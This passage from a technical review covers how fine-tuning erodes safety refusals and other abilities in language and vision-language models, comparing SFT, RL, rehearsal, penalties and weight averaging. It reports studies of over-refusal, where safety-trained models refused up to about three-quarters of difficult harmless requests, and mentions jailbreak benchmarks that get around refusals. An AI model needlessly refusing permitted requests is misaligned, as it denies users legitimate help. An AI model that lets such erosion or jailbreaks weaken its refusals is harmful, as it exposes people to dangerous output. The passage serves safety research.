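| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 98.7% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat | 97.8% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
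| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base | 64.8% | 61.0% | 33.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 63.5% | 46.0% | 32.3% |
| Show-o2 | 89.4% | 56.8% | 60.4% |
| Tar-7B | 66.0% | 75.6% | 67.9% |

The columns use requests from different sources, so a drop in score from one column to the next may partly reflect harder questions. But all the models were given the same questions, and their safety ranking changed between columns. Show-o2 was 23 points safer than Tar-7B on text alone but 19 points less safe when a harmless picture accompanied the harmful question, so a developer who compared them only on text would have picked the less safe model for conversations about images.

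Peng and colleagues observe that most unified models are safer when both the question and the picture are harmful than when only the picture is. They suggest that harmful wording triggers the remaining refusals more effectively than harmful pictures do. JanusFlow, a relative of Janus-Pro, responded safely to 50.5% of requests when both parts were harmful and 19.3% when only the picture was. The two safety-trained vision-language models did slightly better when only the picture was harmful, so the gap is avoidable.

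Gulati and Raval (2026) found a similar gap in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. An automated judge scored a further-trained version of Gemma 3 for misalignment from 0 to 100, using the worst of three answers to each question. The model averaged 41 on text-only tests and 71 on tests with images. These scores measure severity, not the percentage of harmful answers. The further training had also used images, so the tests with images resembled it more closely than the text-only tests did.

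### Is the loss inherent?

The claim that safety and new skills trade off can mean that no setting of the weights supports both. It can also mean, more weakly, that ordinary training doesn't find such a setting, as happened in the two-weight example of forgetting.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) approach the question mathematically in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They consider a developer who adds safety examples to the task data and minimises

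$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$$

where λ is the weight on safety. They define the capability gap *G*<sub>task</sub> as how far the trained model's loss on the new task exceeds the lowest possible loss, and prove that

$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}} \hat{D}(x)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only the requests *x* that can occur in both the safety data and the task data. *D̂*(*x*) is the frequency of the request in the safety data. The KL divergence compares the responses in the safety data, *μ̂*(*x*), with those in the task data, *μ*<sub>f</sub>(*x*). If the two datasets have different responses to the same request, the model can't match both.

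However, the formula gives only an upper bound on how much capability is lost by preserving safety. If the two datasets have no requests in common, the sum is zero and no capability is lost, whatever the value of λ. A companion theorem implies that the safety gap shrinks towards zero as λ grows, provided the safety examples match the original ones. Both results assume that the model is flexible enough to give the ideal response to every request. Under that assumption, a model can learn to write code and still refuse to help with weapons. The theorems therefore show where a conflict could arise, but not that one always does.

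Chen and colleagues also analyse training that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The safety gap then grows by at most the distance the weights move times a measure of how steeply the safety loss can change nearby. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, this constraint kept the safety gap small but left the model worse at the new task than adding safety examples did.

Chen and colleagues found a trade-off in their experiments, but they used Orca, a set of general instructions and answers, in place of safety data. They measured how well the model predicted Orca's answers, not whether it refused harmful requests. The capability gap was smallest after training on code, which has little in common with Orca, and larger after training on Alpaca, which resembles Orca. That fits the theory, but real safety data probably overlap less with ordinary tasks than Orca does with Alpaca.

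An average loss can also hide a few serious failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often a model becomes less safe, rather than limiting its average safety loss. Compared with standard weighted training, its method improved task performance and made such failures less frequent.

### The case for better training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, and counted a response as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. With ordinary settings, 16.0% of responses to harmful requests were unsafe. Adjusting the learning rate, the number of examples per update and the length of training reduced that to 4.6%, and the model's score for following instructions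 rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

The choice of data also mattered. With ordinary settings, 18.5% of responses were unsafe after training on Alpaca, but none were after training on 15,000 examples from Orca. So training on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals, even without special precautions.

Kim and colleagues reduced the rate on Dolly further, to 2.7%, by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

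$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here *θ*<sub>t</sub> is the set of weights after step *t*, and η is the fraction of the previous average kept at each step. They attribute the result to the average retaining part of the initial model. But with η at 0.25, the value in their ablation study, the initial weights' share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps. If they ran exactly this formula, that explanation can't be right, though this doesn't change the improvement they measured.

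Better settings also reduced the damage in other models, but didn't always remove it. For Qwen2.5-3B, unsafe responses to direct requests fell from 63.5% with ordinary settings to 13.3% with adjusted settings and 3.1% with averaging. The adjusted settings also made Qwen answer fewer harmless requests (80.0%, down from 88.6%), but averaging largely avoided this. On WildJailbreak, a harder test with prompts designed to get around refusals, the averaged models still responded unsafely to 37–71% of prompts. Kim and colleagues don't list the initial models' rates beside these, so some of the failures may predate fine-tuning.

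Guo and colleagues' results partly support this account. When they trained all the weights, they used a learning rate that Kim and colleagues had found to keep unsafe responses high, which may explain why 100 harmless examples did so much damage. When they used LoRA with the same examples, only 2.4% of Llama's responses were unsafe, and its MMLU score barely fell. But after 5,000 examples, 44.8% of its responses were unsafe, while its MMLU score was still 65.3%. LoRA therefore delayed Llama's loss of safety but didn't prevent it. Qwen lost less, with 9.1% of its responses unsafe after 5,000 examples.

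### Whether the refusals are still there

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer connects that recognition to a refusal. They call this connection "safety routing" and locate the failure in the last layers. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches the related conclusion that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

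Part of the evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, whose diagonal contains the importance scores that elastic weight consolidation uses. Guo and colleagues use its largest eigenvalue to measure how strongly a small change to the weights can affect the probability of a given answer. In the down-projection matrix of the last layer's feed-forward network, this measure rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals after the harmless training, but by a factor of only 1.2 for answers to science questions.

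That difference may result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. The measure depends on the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which tends to be small when the model is almost certain to refuse and larger when a refusal is unlikely. The measure would therefore tend to rise in a model that stops refusing, whatever internal change made it stop.

A second experiment copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the final layer's state removed 96.9% of the difference between the two models' preference for refusing. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause, but the model computes its next token directly from that state, so copying it would remove nearly all the difference even if the damage had begun much earlier.

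The recovery tests are more informative. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe responses back to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 examples were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Making replies begin with an apology, without changing any weights, reduced unsafe responses from 59.6% to 2.1% for Llama given extra refusal training on about 10,000 examples. The rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version given 256 such examples.

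So the models could still produce refusals, which fits the idea that fine-tuning changed their disposition to refuse. But starting a response with an apology could make a model decline a harmless request too. The recovered refusals of harmful requests show that the model still distinguishes them from harmless ones only if the apology doesn't also make it refuse harmless requests.

### Replaying safe answers or old outputs

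Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured both kinds of refusal in two assistants, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which they trained with LoRA on three tasks in sequence: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Without any protection, the models gave more unsafe responses after training than before in all six possible task orders. The average rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order made a large difference. After training on science questions, Llama's rate was 10.4% when that task came first but averaged 47.7% when it came last.

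For the main comparison, they mixed 500 safety-related requests into each task's 5,000 examples: 350 harmful ones and 150 that looked suspicious but were harmless. They then varied two parts of the training independently. One taught the model a good response to each request, either a refusal or a helpful answer. The other kept the model's outputs on those requests close to the initial model's. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Needless" refusals are those on a difficult set of harmless requests.

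| Training | Mistral, unsafe | Mistral, needless refusals | Llama, unsafe | Llama, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With good responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With old outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the tasks alone made Llama less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. It responded unsafely to 32 more of every 100 harmful requests, but refused 61 fewer of every 100 difficult harmless ones.

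Training Llama to stay close to its old outputs while it learned new tasks preserved its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Its code score still rose from 7.3 to 53.9, slightly above the 52.8 it reached when trained on the tasks alone. This is the best evidence here against the stronger version of the trade-off, because the same weights supported the new skill and the old behaviour. However, it comes from LoRA training on text, and turning a language model into a unified one changes far more.

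On Mistral, matching the old outputs couldn't produce a safe model, because the initial model already responded unsafely to half the harmful requests. Teaching the model good responses almost eliminated unsafe ones, but it then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. These refusals barely affected the scores on the three tasks. In two task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the version with both parts using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, but unsafe responses rose by 1 to 6 points.

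## Training choices that limit the loss

Llama-3-8B lost many of its refusals under one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's training methods but kept them under another, so a loss in one training run doesn't show that the loss was unavoidable. Developers choose the learning rate, the source of the training answers, which weights can change and what the loss function measures, and each choice affects how much of the initial model's behaviour remains.

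### What counts as a trade-off

Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and records two numbers for each: its gain on the new task, *G*, and its retention of old abilities, *R*. Version *j* dominates version *i* if

$$G_j \ge G_i \quad\text{and}\quad R_j \ge R_i, \quad\text{with at least one of the two strictly greater}$$

A version of a model is on the Pareto frontier if no other version is better on one quantity and at least as good on the other. Versions on the frontier involve a trade-off, because a developer can move from one to another and get more of one quantity only by accepting less of the other. A single training run gives one point, which may lie far below the frontier. The frontier covers only the methods and settings that someone has tried, so a new method can always push it outwards.

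A single training run can be misleading about how much old ability a model must lose to learn a new task. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language weights of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the model reached 91.6% on the new task, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar images fell by 33.6 points, from 61.8% to little better than guessing. With a tenth of that learning rate, it reached 91.4% on the new task and lost 1.5 points on the unfamiliar questions. Few developers would give up 32 points of old ability to gain 0.2 points on the new task, so the size of the trade-off matters as well as whether there is one.

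### Reinforcement learning and imitation

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared whole frontiers for SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, giving both methods the same prompts. In SFT, the model imitated only correct answers, taken from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. In RL, the model generated its own answers and received a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the initial model.

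The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, discarded those more than two points below the frontier, and fitted a curve through the rest. They measured retention with six unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code. In a fourth comparison, they taught OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

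In all four cases, both RL and SFT improved the new skill, but SFT lowered the old scores while RL hardly changed them. The loss under SFT was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain in the new skill came with a sharp drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old ability until accuracy on the new task became high. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off under SFT in chemistry, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

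In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference with other tasks. They trained models to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions or play Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The answers used for SFT came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and were all correct. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average change on other tasks, both in percentage points.

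| Model and method | Following instructions | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

RL dominated SFT in three of the six comparisons. In the other three, SFT learned more of the new task but lost more of the old ones, so the choice depends on which matters more to the developer. The old tasks included two safety tests, but the averages don't show how much of the loss was in refusals.

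Part of the loss may again have been a change in how the models answered. Before training, Llama's replies in general conversation beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. That figure was 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, and 42.0% after RL. The SFT model may have been treating every message as a number puzzle, which it could do without having lost the ability to converse.

RL differs from SFT in several ways, and both groups tested which differences matter. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a form of RL that trains only on the model's own correct answers. The model retained about as much as it did with ordinary RL. They also tried a method that learns from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty that RL often includes and found little difference, except when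 they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The main benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) gives the same explanation for models that take in images.

The answers also need to come from a fairly recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the initial model once and trained on them with SFT, the model still forgot a lot. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, its accuracy roughly matched or exceeded that from SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than RL, which samples answers at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt, and Chen and colleagues generated five.

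Both approaches work only if the model already gives a good answer some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A language model with newly added image tokens would almost never produce a recognisable picture by chance. RL therefore can't replace the first stage of unification, which teaches the model to produce images, but it could refine a model that already produces them.

### The nearest correct answer

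Shenfeld and colleagues propose that many different models can solve a new task equally well, and that RL tends to find one whose outputs are close to the initial model's. A small example makes this concrete. Suppose the initial model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both A and B are correct. If training only removes C and rescales the rest, A and B end up with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. With the new model first, the divergence is

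$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{initial}) = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{0.6} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{0.3} = \ln\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.105$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the model instead imitates a teacher who always answers B, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or 1.204. Both models are always correct, but the second has moved more than eleven times as far by this measure.

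No fully correct model can do better than 0.105. For any distribution *q* over the correct answers, and initial distribution *p*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big) - \ln P(\text{correct})$$

The last term is fixed at 0.105 because the initial model was right 90% of the time. The other term is zero only if *q* keeps the original proportions of A and B. Sampling answers and keeping the correct ones produces exactly those proportions.

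Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to this nearest solution under idealised conditions, which they note neural networks don't generally meet. RL can miss the nearest solution even in the example. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, the first step of RL raises A's score by twice as much as B's, because A comes up twice as often. This makes A more likely relative to B, but even a model that ended up always answering A would have a divergence of only 0.511.

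The order of the two distributions also matters. The theorem puts the new model first, but the "forgetting law" that Shenfeld and colleagues propose puts the initial model first and averages over prompts from the new task. In that order, removing C completely gives an infinite divergence, because the initial model gave C a 10% probability. Real models never give an answer exactly zero probability, so the divergence stays finite. If C keeps 1% and A and B share the rest two to one, it is 0.144. If B gets 98% and the others 1% each, it is 2.33. Both orders rank the same model as closer here, but proving the theorem in one order doesn't establish the forgetting law in the other.

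### How well divergence predicts forgetting

To test the law on hundreds of fully trained models, Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

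A curve fitted to the divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing, and SFT and RL results fell on the same curve. Calculated with the new model first, the divergence explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, and measures of change in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%. For the language models, the law explained 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

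They also tested the idea experimentally. For each digit, they calculated the correct set of label probabilities closest to the initial network's own predictions, then used SFT to train on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" version forgot less than RL did. Ordinary SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. These results are better evidence than the correlation was that the harm comes from imitating answers unlike the model's own, rather than from imitation itself.

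Later studies found a weaker relationship. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which means divergence accounts for 27% of the variation in forgetting. Their 18 results come from two small models, three tasks and three training methods. Pooling the tasks probably understates the relationship, because divergences reached 1,255 on Countdown but only 61 on instruction following and 48 on MMLU. When the correlation is calculated for each task from the published figures, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both Countdown and MMLU.

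Each of those higher figures is based on only six results, and they are high largely because RL produced little divergence and little forgetting. The pattern is less regular among the SFT runs. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after training on its own answers to MMLU questions, with a divergence of 39, but only 28.9 points after training on the larger model's answers, with a divergence of 48.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law on models that learned new facts from documents. When the models trained on invented news articles, divergence correlated positively with forgetting in all four comparisons, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. When they trained on biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation covers only six models,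 and the biomedical texts generally caused less forgetting, so there was less variation to explain.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues reported in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (May 2026) that RL retained more than SFT even though the RL model's outputs had diverged further from the initial model's. They also used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and science questions, but they applied RL to a model that had already gone through SFT, measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and published no divergence values. The result therefore doesn't test the law directly, but it does suggest that a model's outputs on old tasks can change considerably without lowering its scores.

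Rojas Nunez and colleagues propose that retention depends on preserving the attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that the initial model relied on. After two passes through the data, the RL model still used 72.5% of them and the SFT model 59.0%. This is an early result from one model and one task. For now, divergence on the new task is a useful warning when a developer compares training methods on the same data, but it can't replace tests of the old behaviour.

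### Why new data alone can push out old behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a simple case in which a model's output is a mixture. With probability β it behaves in the old way, and with probability 1 − β in the new way. If the two kinds of output never overlap, the loss from imitating only new data, apart from a constant, is

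$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta) = \ln\frac{1}{1-\beta} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}})$$

where *p*<sub>new</sub> is the distribution of the new data, *q*<sub>β</sub> the whole model and *q*<sub>new</sub> its new component. Only the first term depends on β. It is 0.693 if half the output is old behaviour, 0.105 if a tenth is, and zero only if none is. The best possible fit to the new data therefore gives up the old behaviour completely, even if the model could reproduce it perfectly. The minimum is also at zero when the two kinds of output overlap, as long as they aren't identical.

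With rehearsal, some of the training examples show the old behaviour. If their fraction is λ, the training loss is lowest when the model's share of old behaviour, β, also equals λ, so a model trained on 10% old data keeps exactly 10% old behaviour.

The theory's mixture has no prompts, so the result is less serious than it sounds. A real model can use the prompt to choose between the new behaviour and the old one, so the two need not compete. The theory fits best when a model stops using the prompt to tell the tasks apart, as with the model that counted boots after learning to count.

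Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that RL preserves the old behaviour, but they assume that its target distribution already includes the right share of that behaviour. A KL penalty towards the initial model can provide such a target, but a reward for correct answers alone doesn't. Chen and colleagues mostly found that RL retained as much of the old behaviour without the penalty, so this proof can't be the whole explanation.

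Imitation can do harm even when the training answers contain no mistakes. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) studies a simple classifier that can phrase each of two answers in several ways, as a person might reply to 2 + 2 with "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". If a teacher almost always uses the same phrase for yes but varies the phrase for no, imitation strongly raises the score of the yes phrase. The classifier gives whichever phrase scores highest, so it can start saying yes to old questions whose answer is no.

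Liang and colleagues prove that SFT causes such errors on a task the model had mastered, provided the new prompts differ from the average in some consistent direction and training isn't too long. RL rewards all correct phrasings equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them doesn't acquire one. A language model starts with preferences and is far more complicated than the classifier in the proof. But the proof shows that checking that every training answer is correct isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

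### Smaller changes to the weights

RL isn't always practical because it needs a way to score answers. The table lists the main alternatives that work with ordinary training data.

| Method | How it limits the loss | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | Each step changes the weights less | Trial runs to find the rate, and sometimes less learning |
| Few trained weights | Most of the network stays fixed | Sometimes less learning |
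| Rehearsal | The loss also measures old tasks | Suitable old data and longer training |
| Penalty on output change | The loss also measures departures from the old outputs | Running the initial model during training |
| Context distillation | The initial model, given extra text, supplies the target | Running the initial model during training |
| Weight averaging | Part of the weight change is undone afterwards | Both checkpoints and tests of different mixtures |

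The simplest choice to try is a low learning rate. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained at a low rate gained 9.5 points on ImageNet, and its score on unfamiliar questions and images didn't fall. Their best ImageNet settings also worked on other material. The 3-billion-parameter version went from 18% to 84% at identifying blood cells under a microscope and lost 0.6 points elsewhere. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost more after ImageNet training, 3.7 points. When trained with LoRA instead, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 91.1% on ImageNet and lost 3.0 points elsewhere. Training only the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model, caused no measurable loss, but the model reached only 86.9% on ImageNet.

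Chen and colleagues had less success with a low learning rate. When they cut it to a tenth for SFT on a model's own answers, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. The results may differ because Li and colleagues' tasks required only a single letter as the answer, while Chen and colleagues' answers included reasoning. Forgetting also depends on which parts of the network are trained. *Model-Dowser* (2026) reports severe forgetting in LLaVA and NVILA when fine-tuning extends to the deeper layers of the language model, and it limits the damage by changing only selected weights. Elastic weight consolidation and training only the attention or gate and up matrices also restrict change to particular weights.

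Even Li and colleagues' best settings did not prevent one kind of forgetting. The team tested the 3-billion-parameter model on more ImageNet photographs but asked for facts about the objects, such as an animal's habitat, instead of their names. Despite the low learning rate, accuracy fell from 53.4% before training to 43.0% afterwards. The model could still answer new questions about other kinds of picture, but it became worse at new questions about the kind it had trained on.

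To find out why, they replaced one wrong option with the name of the object. Before training, this lowered the model's accuracy from 53.3% to 42.1%. After training, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 5.6%, far below chance, because the model now usually chose the name whatever the question asked. It had learned to name the object whenever it saw a photograph of this kind. Smaller changes to the weights didn't prevent this, because training on the new data rewarded that response.

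### Rehearsal

Mixing in other data solved this problem. When Li and colleagues took half of the training examples from the general image instructions in the LLaVA training set, accuracy on ImageNet stayed within about a point of its previous level, and accuracy on the factual questions improved markedly. Raising the share to 70% didn't help further. Adding questions that asked the model to name flowers helped very little, and adding questions about text in pictures helped more, so variety in the tasks mattered more than the number of pictures. The added examples didn't need to use ImageNet photographs.

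Mixing general instructions into the new training data is rehearsal only in a loose sense, because they stand in for the original training data, which few developers have. If half the examples in each run are general ones, the run is twice as long as one on the new data alone. *SEFE* (2025) points out that retraining on all the old and new data whenever requirements change takes a great deal of computation. Mixing the modalities early in pretraining avoids a separate rehearsal stage, but developers can't do this once the language model is finished.

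Rehearsal can also make RL more reliable. If a model shows some old behaviour in only 1% of its outputs, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no example of it, and the update from such a batch does not reflect that behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest adding a few old examples to each batch and reweighting the samples so that the average update stays the same. If 5% of samples come from old data, the chance that a batch contains no old behaviour falls to 2%.

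When a model learns tasks in sequence, a good learning rate may matter more than rehearsal. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance, in that order. Without rehearsal, simple fine-tuning scored 79.1% on satellite images at the end of the sequence, compared with 66.0% for the best of six existing methods. Adding rehearsal to simple fine-tuning changed its score little, to 78.9%. The test questions were all about images, so the scores don't show whether the model kept its plain-text ability or its refusals.

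### Penalties and context distillation

A developer who wants to add facts to a finished assistant usually has only documents, without questions or a reward signal to train on. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared several ways of training on such documents. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on 5,000 invented news articles.

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
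|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| With a penalty on output change | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning at a rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Context distillation, rate chosen the same way | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The KL penalty barely reduced the loss in mathematics. But on the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, it nearly eliminated the losses in instruction following and mathematics, though the model scored only 37.4% on new facts, compared with 44.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the penalty or to LoRA, because Padmanabhan and colleagues ran both at the learning rate that taught the most new facts and didn't look for a better one.

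Penalties worked better in earlier experiments, where they applied to text or requests outside the new task and kept Janus-Pro's English and Llama's refusals almost intact. In this experiment, the penalty seems to have applied to the articles the model was learning, so it worked against the changes that training was meant to make.

Context distillation avoids that conflict by using the initial model, with extra information, as the teacher. Suppose an article reports that a town has elected a mayor called Ruiz, and its next sentence mentions the new mayor by name. A frozen copy of the initial model reads both sentences. The model in training sees only the second and learns to predict its words as the frozen copy did, so it has to store the fact in its weights. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' version, called DiSC, the loss is

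$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{initial}}(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\|\,P_{\text{new}}(s_i)\big)$$

where the *s*<sub>i</sub> are sentences of the article and the sum covers *k* of them, five in most runs. The target at each position is the initial model's full distribution over possible next words, whereas ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the one word the journalist used. Training therefore teaches the fact without pushing the model as hard towards the article's wording.

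For this model, context distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four measures, so the ordinary run was well short of the best achievable trade-off. Compared with fine-tuning at a more careful learning rate, context distillation learned more facts and was slightly better at following instructions, but was slightly worse at mathematics and 5.5 points worse at code. It needs one extra pass of each article through the frozen model, but no text generation during training. On the biomedical texts, its advantage was sometimes tiny. For Llama-3.1-8B, it beat fine-tuning by one point, which is a difference of two questions.

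The losses from ordinary fine-tuning were mostly in instruction following, mathematics and code, the skills that post-training had improved most. Across the seven tests of old ability, the correlation between a model's gain from post-training and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models, and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The gain and the loss are both calculated using the post-trained model's score before fine-tuning, so random error in that score raises the correlation somewhat. Still, the result suggests that a developer who can include only a little rehearsal should use it for what the model learned last.

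### Averaging the weights

A developer can also let ordinary training run its course and undo part of the change afterwards:

$$W = (1-a)\,W_{\text{initial}} + a\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

where *a* is between 0 and 1. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) already listed such merging among the remedies for forgetting. It needs no further training, and testing different values of *a* traces out a curve of results at little cost, from which the developer can choose. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, it reversed most of the losses but also removed many of the incidental gains.

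Other methods choose which changes to keep instead of shrinking them all equally. *Model Tailor* (2024), a method for models that take in images, keeps at least 90% of the original weights and takes the rest from the fine-tuned model. It reports keeping about 99% of the original performance on old tasks and reaching 97% of ordinary fine-tuning's performance on new ones. *AdaDARE-γ* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also selects the most relevant changes and controls how strongly to add them, again without retraining.

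Averaging the weights of two checkpoints can fail completely when no good weights lie between them. In the two-weight example of forgetting, only (3, −1) gives correct answers to both questions, but every average of the initial weights (1, 1) and the trained weights (3, 1) has a second weight of 1.

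## Detecting changes in behaviour

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions barely changed its average score on a broad set of benchmarks. After correcting for lucky guesses, the score rose from 54.5% to 55.1%. But more than a fifth of the individual results changed, with the model newly failing 10.8% of the questions and newly solving another 11.4%.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* by comparing the two models question by question. They argue that facts aren't interchangeable, so learning one US president's name doesn't make up for forgetting another's.

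### Counting losses and gains separately

This method counts a question as forgotten if the model's answer changes from right to wrong, and as a gain if it changes from wrong to right. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so some changes occur only because the model guessed right in one test and wrong in the other.

To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. Such a model makes *k* − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so dividing its wrong answers by *k* − 1 gives the number of lucky guesses. A loss by chance requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer afterwards:

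$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-a_{\text{after}}\right)$$

Here *a* is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

For example, a model might answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training and 780 after, with 70 newly wrong and 50 newly right. The average drops by only 2 points, but raw forgetting is 7%. Some of that is due to guessing. The 20% of answers that were wrong before training imply that about another 6.7% were lucky guesses. After training 22% of answers are wrong, so we would expect about 22% of those lucky guesses, or 1.5% of all questions, to become wrong by chance. Subtracting this leaves forgetting of about 5.5%. A correction of the same size reduces gains from 5% to about 3.5%.

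The correction assumes that a model is equally likely to choose any option when it guesses, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Neither assumption is reliable. When GPT-4 couldn't determine whether a number was prime, it gave the same answer almost every time.

The formula also applies the overall error rate of 22% to the questions the model had guessed, which are probably harder for it than the rest. If the model still doesn't know those answers and makes new guesses, it will get three-quarters of them wrong. In the example, luck would then explain 50 of the 70 losses and all 50 gains, leaving real forgetting of 2%. If the model instead repeats its old guesses, luck explains none of the changes and forgetting is the full 7%. Running the unchanged model several times helps show which case is closer.

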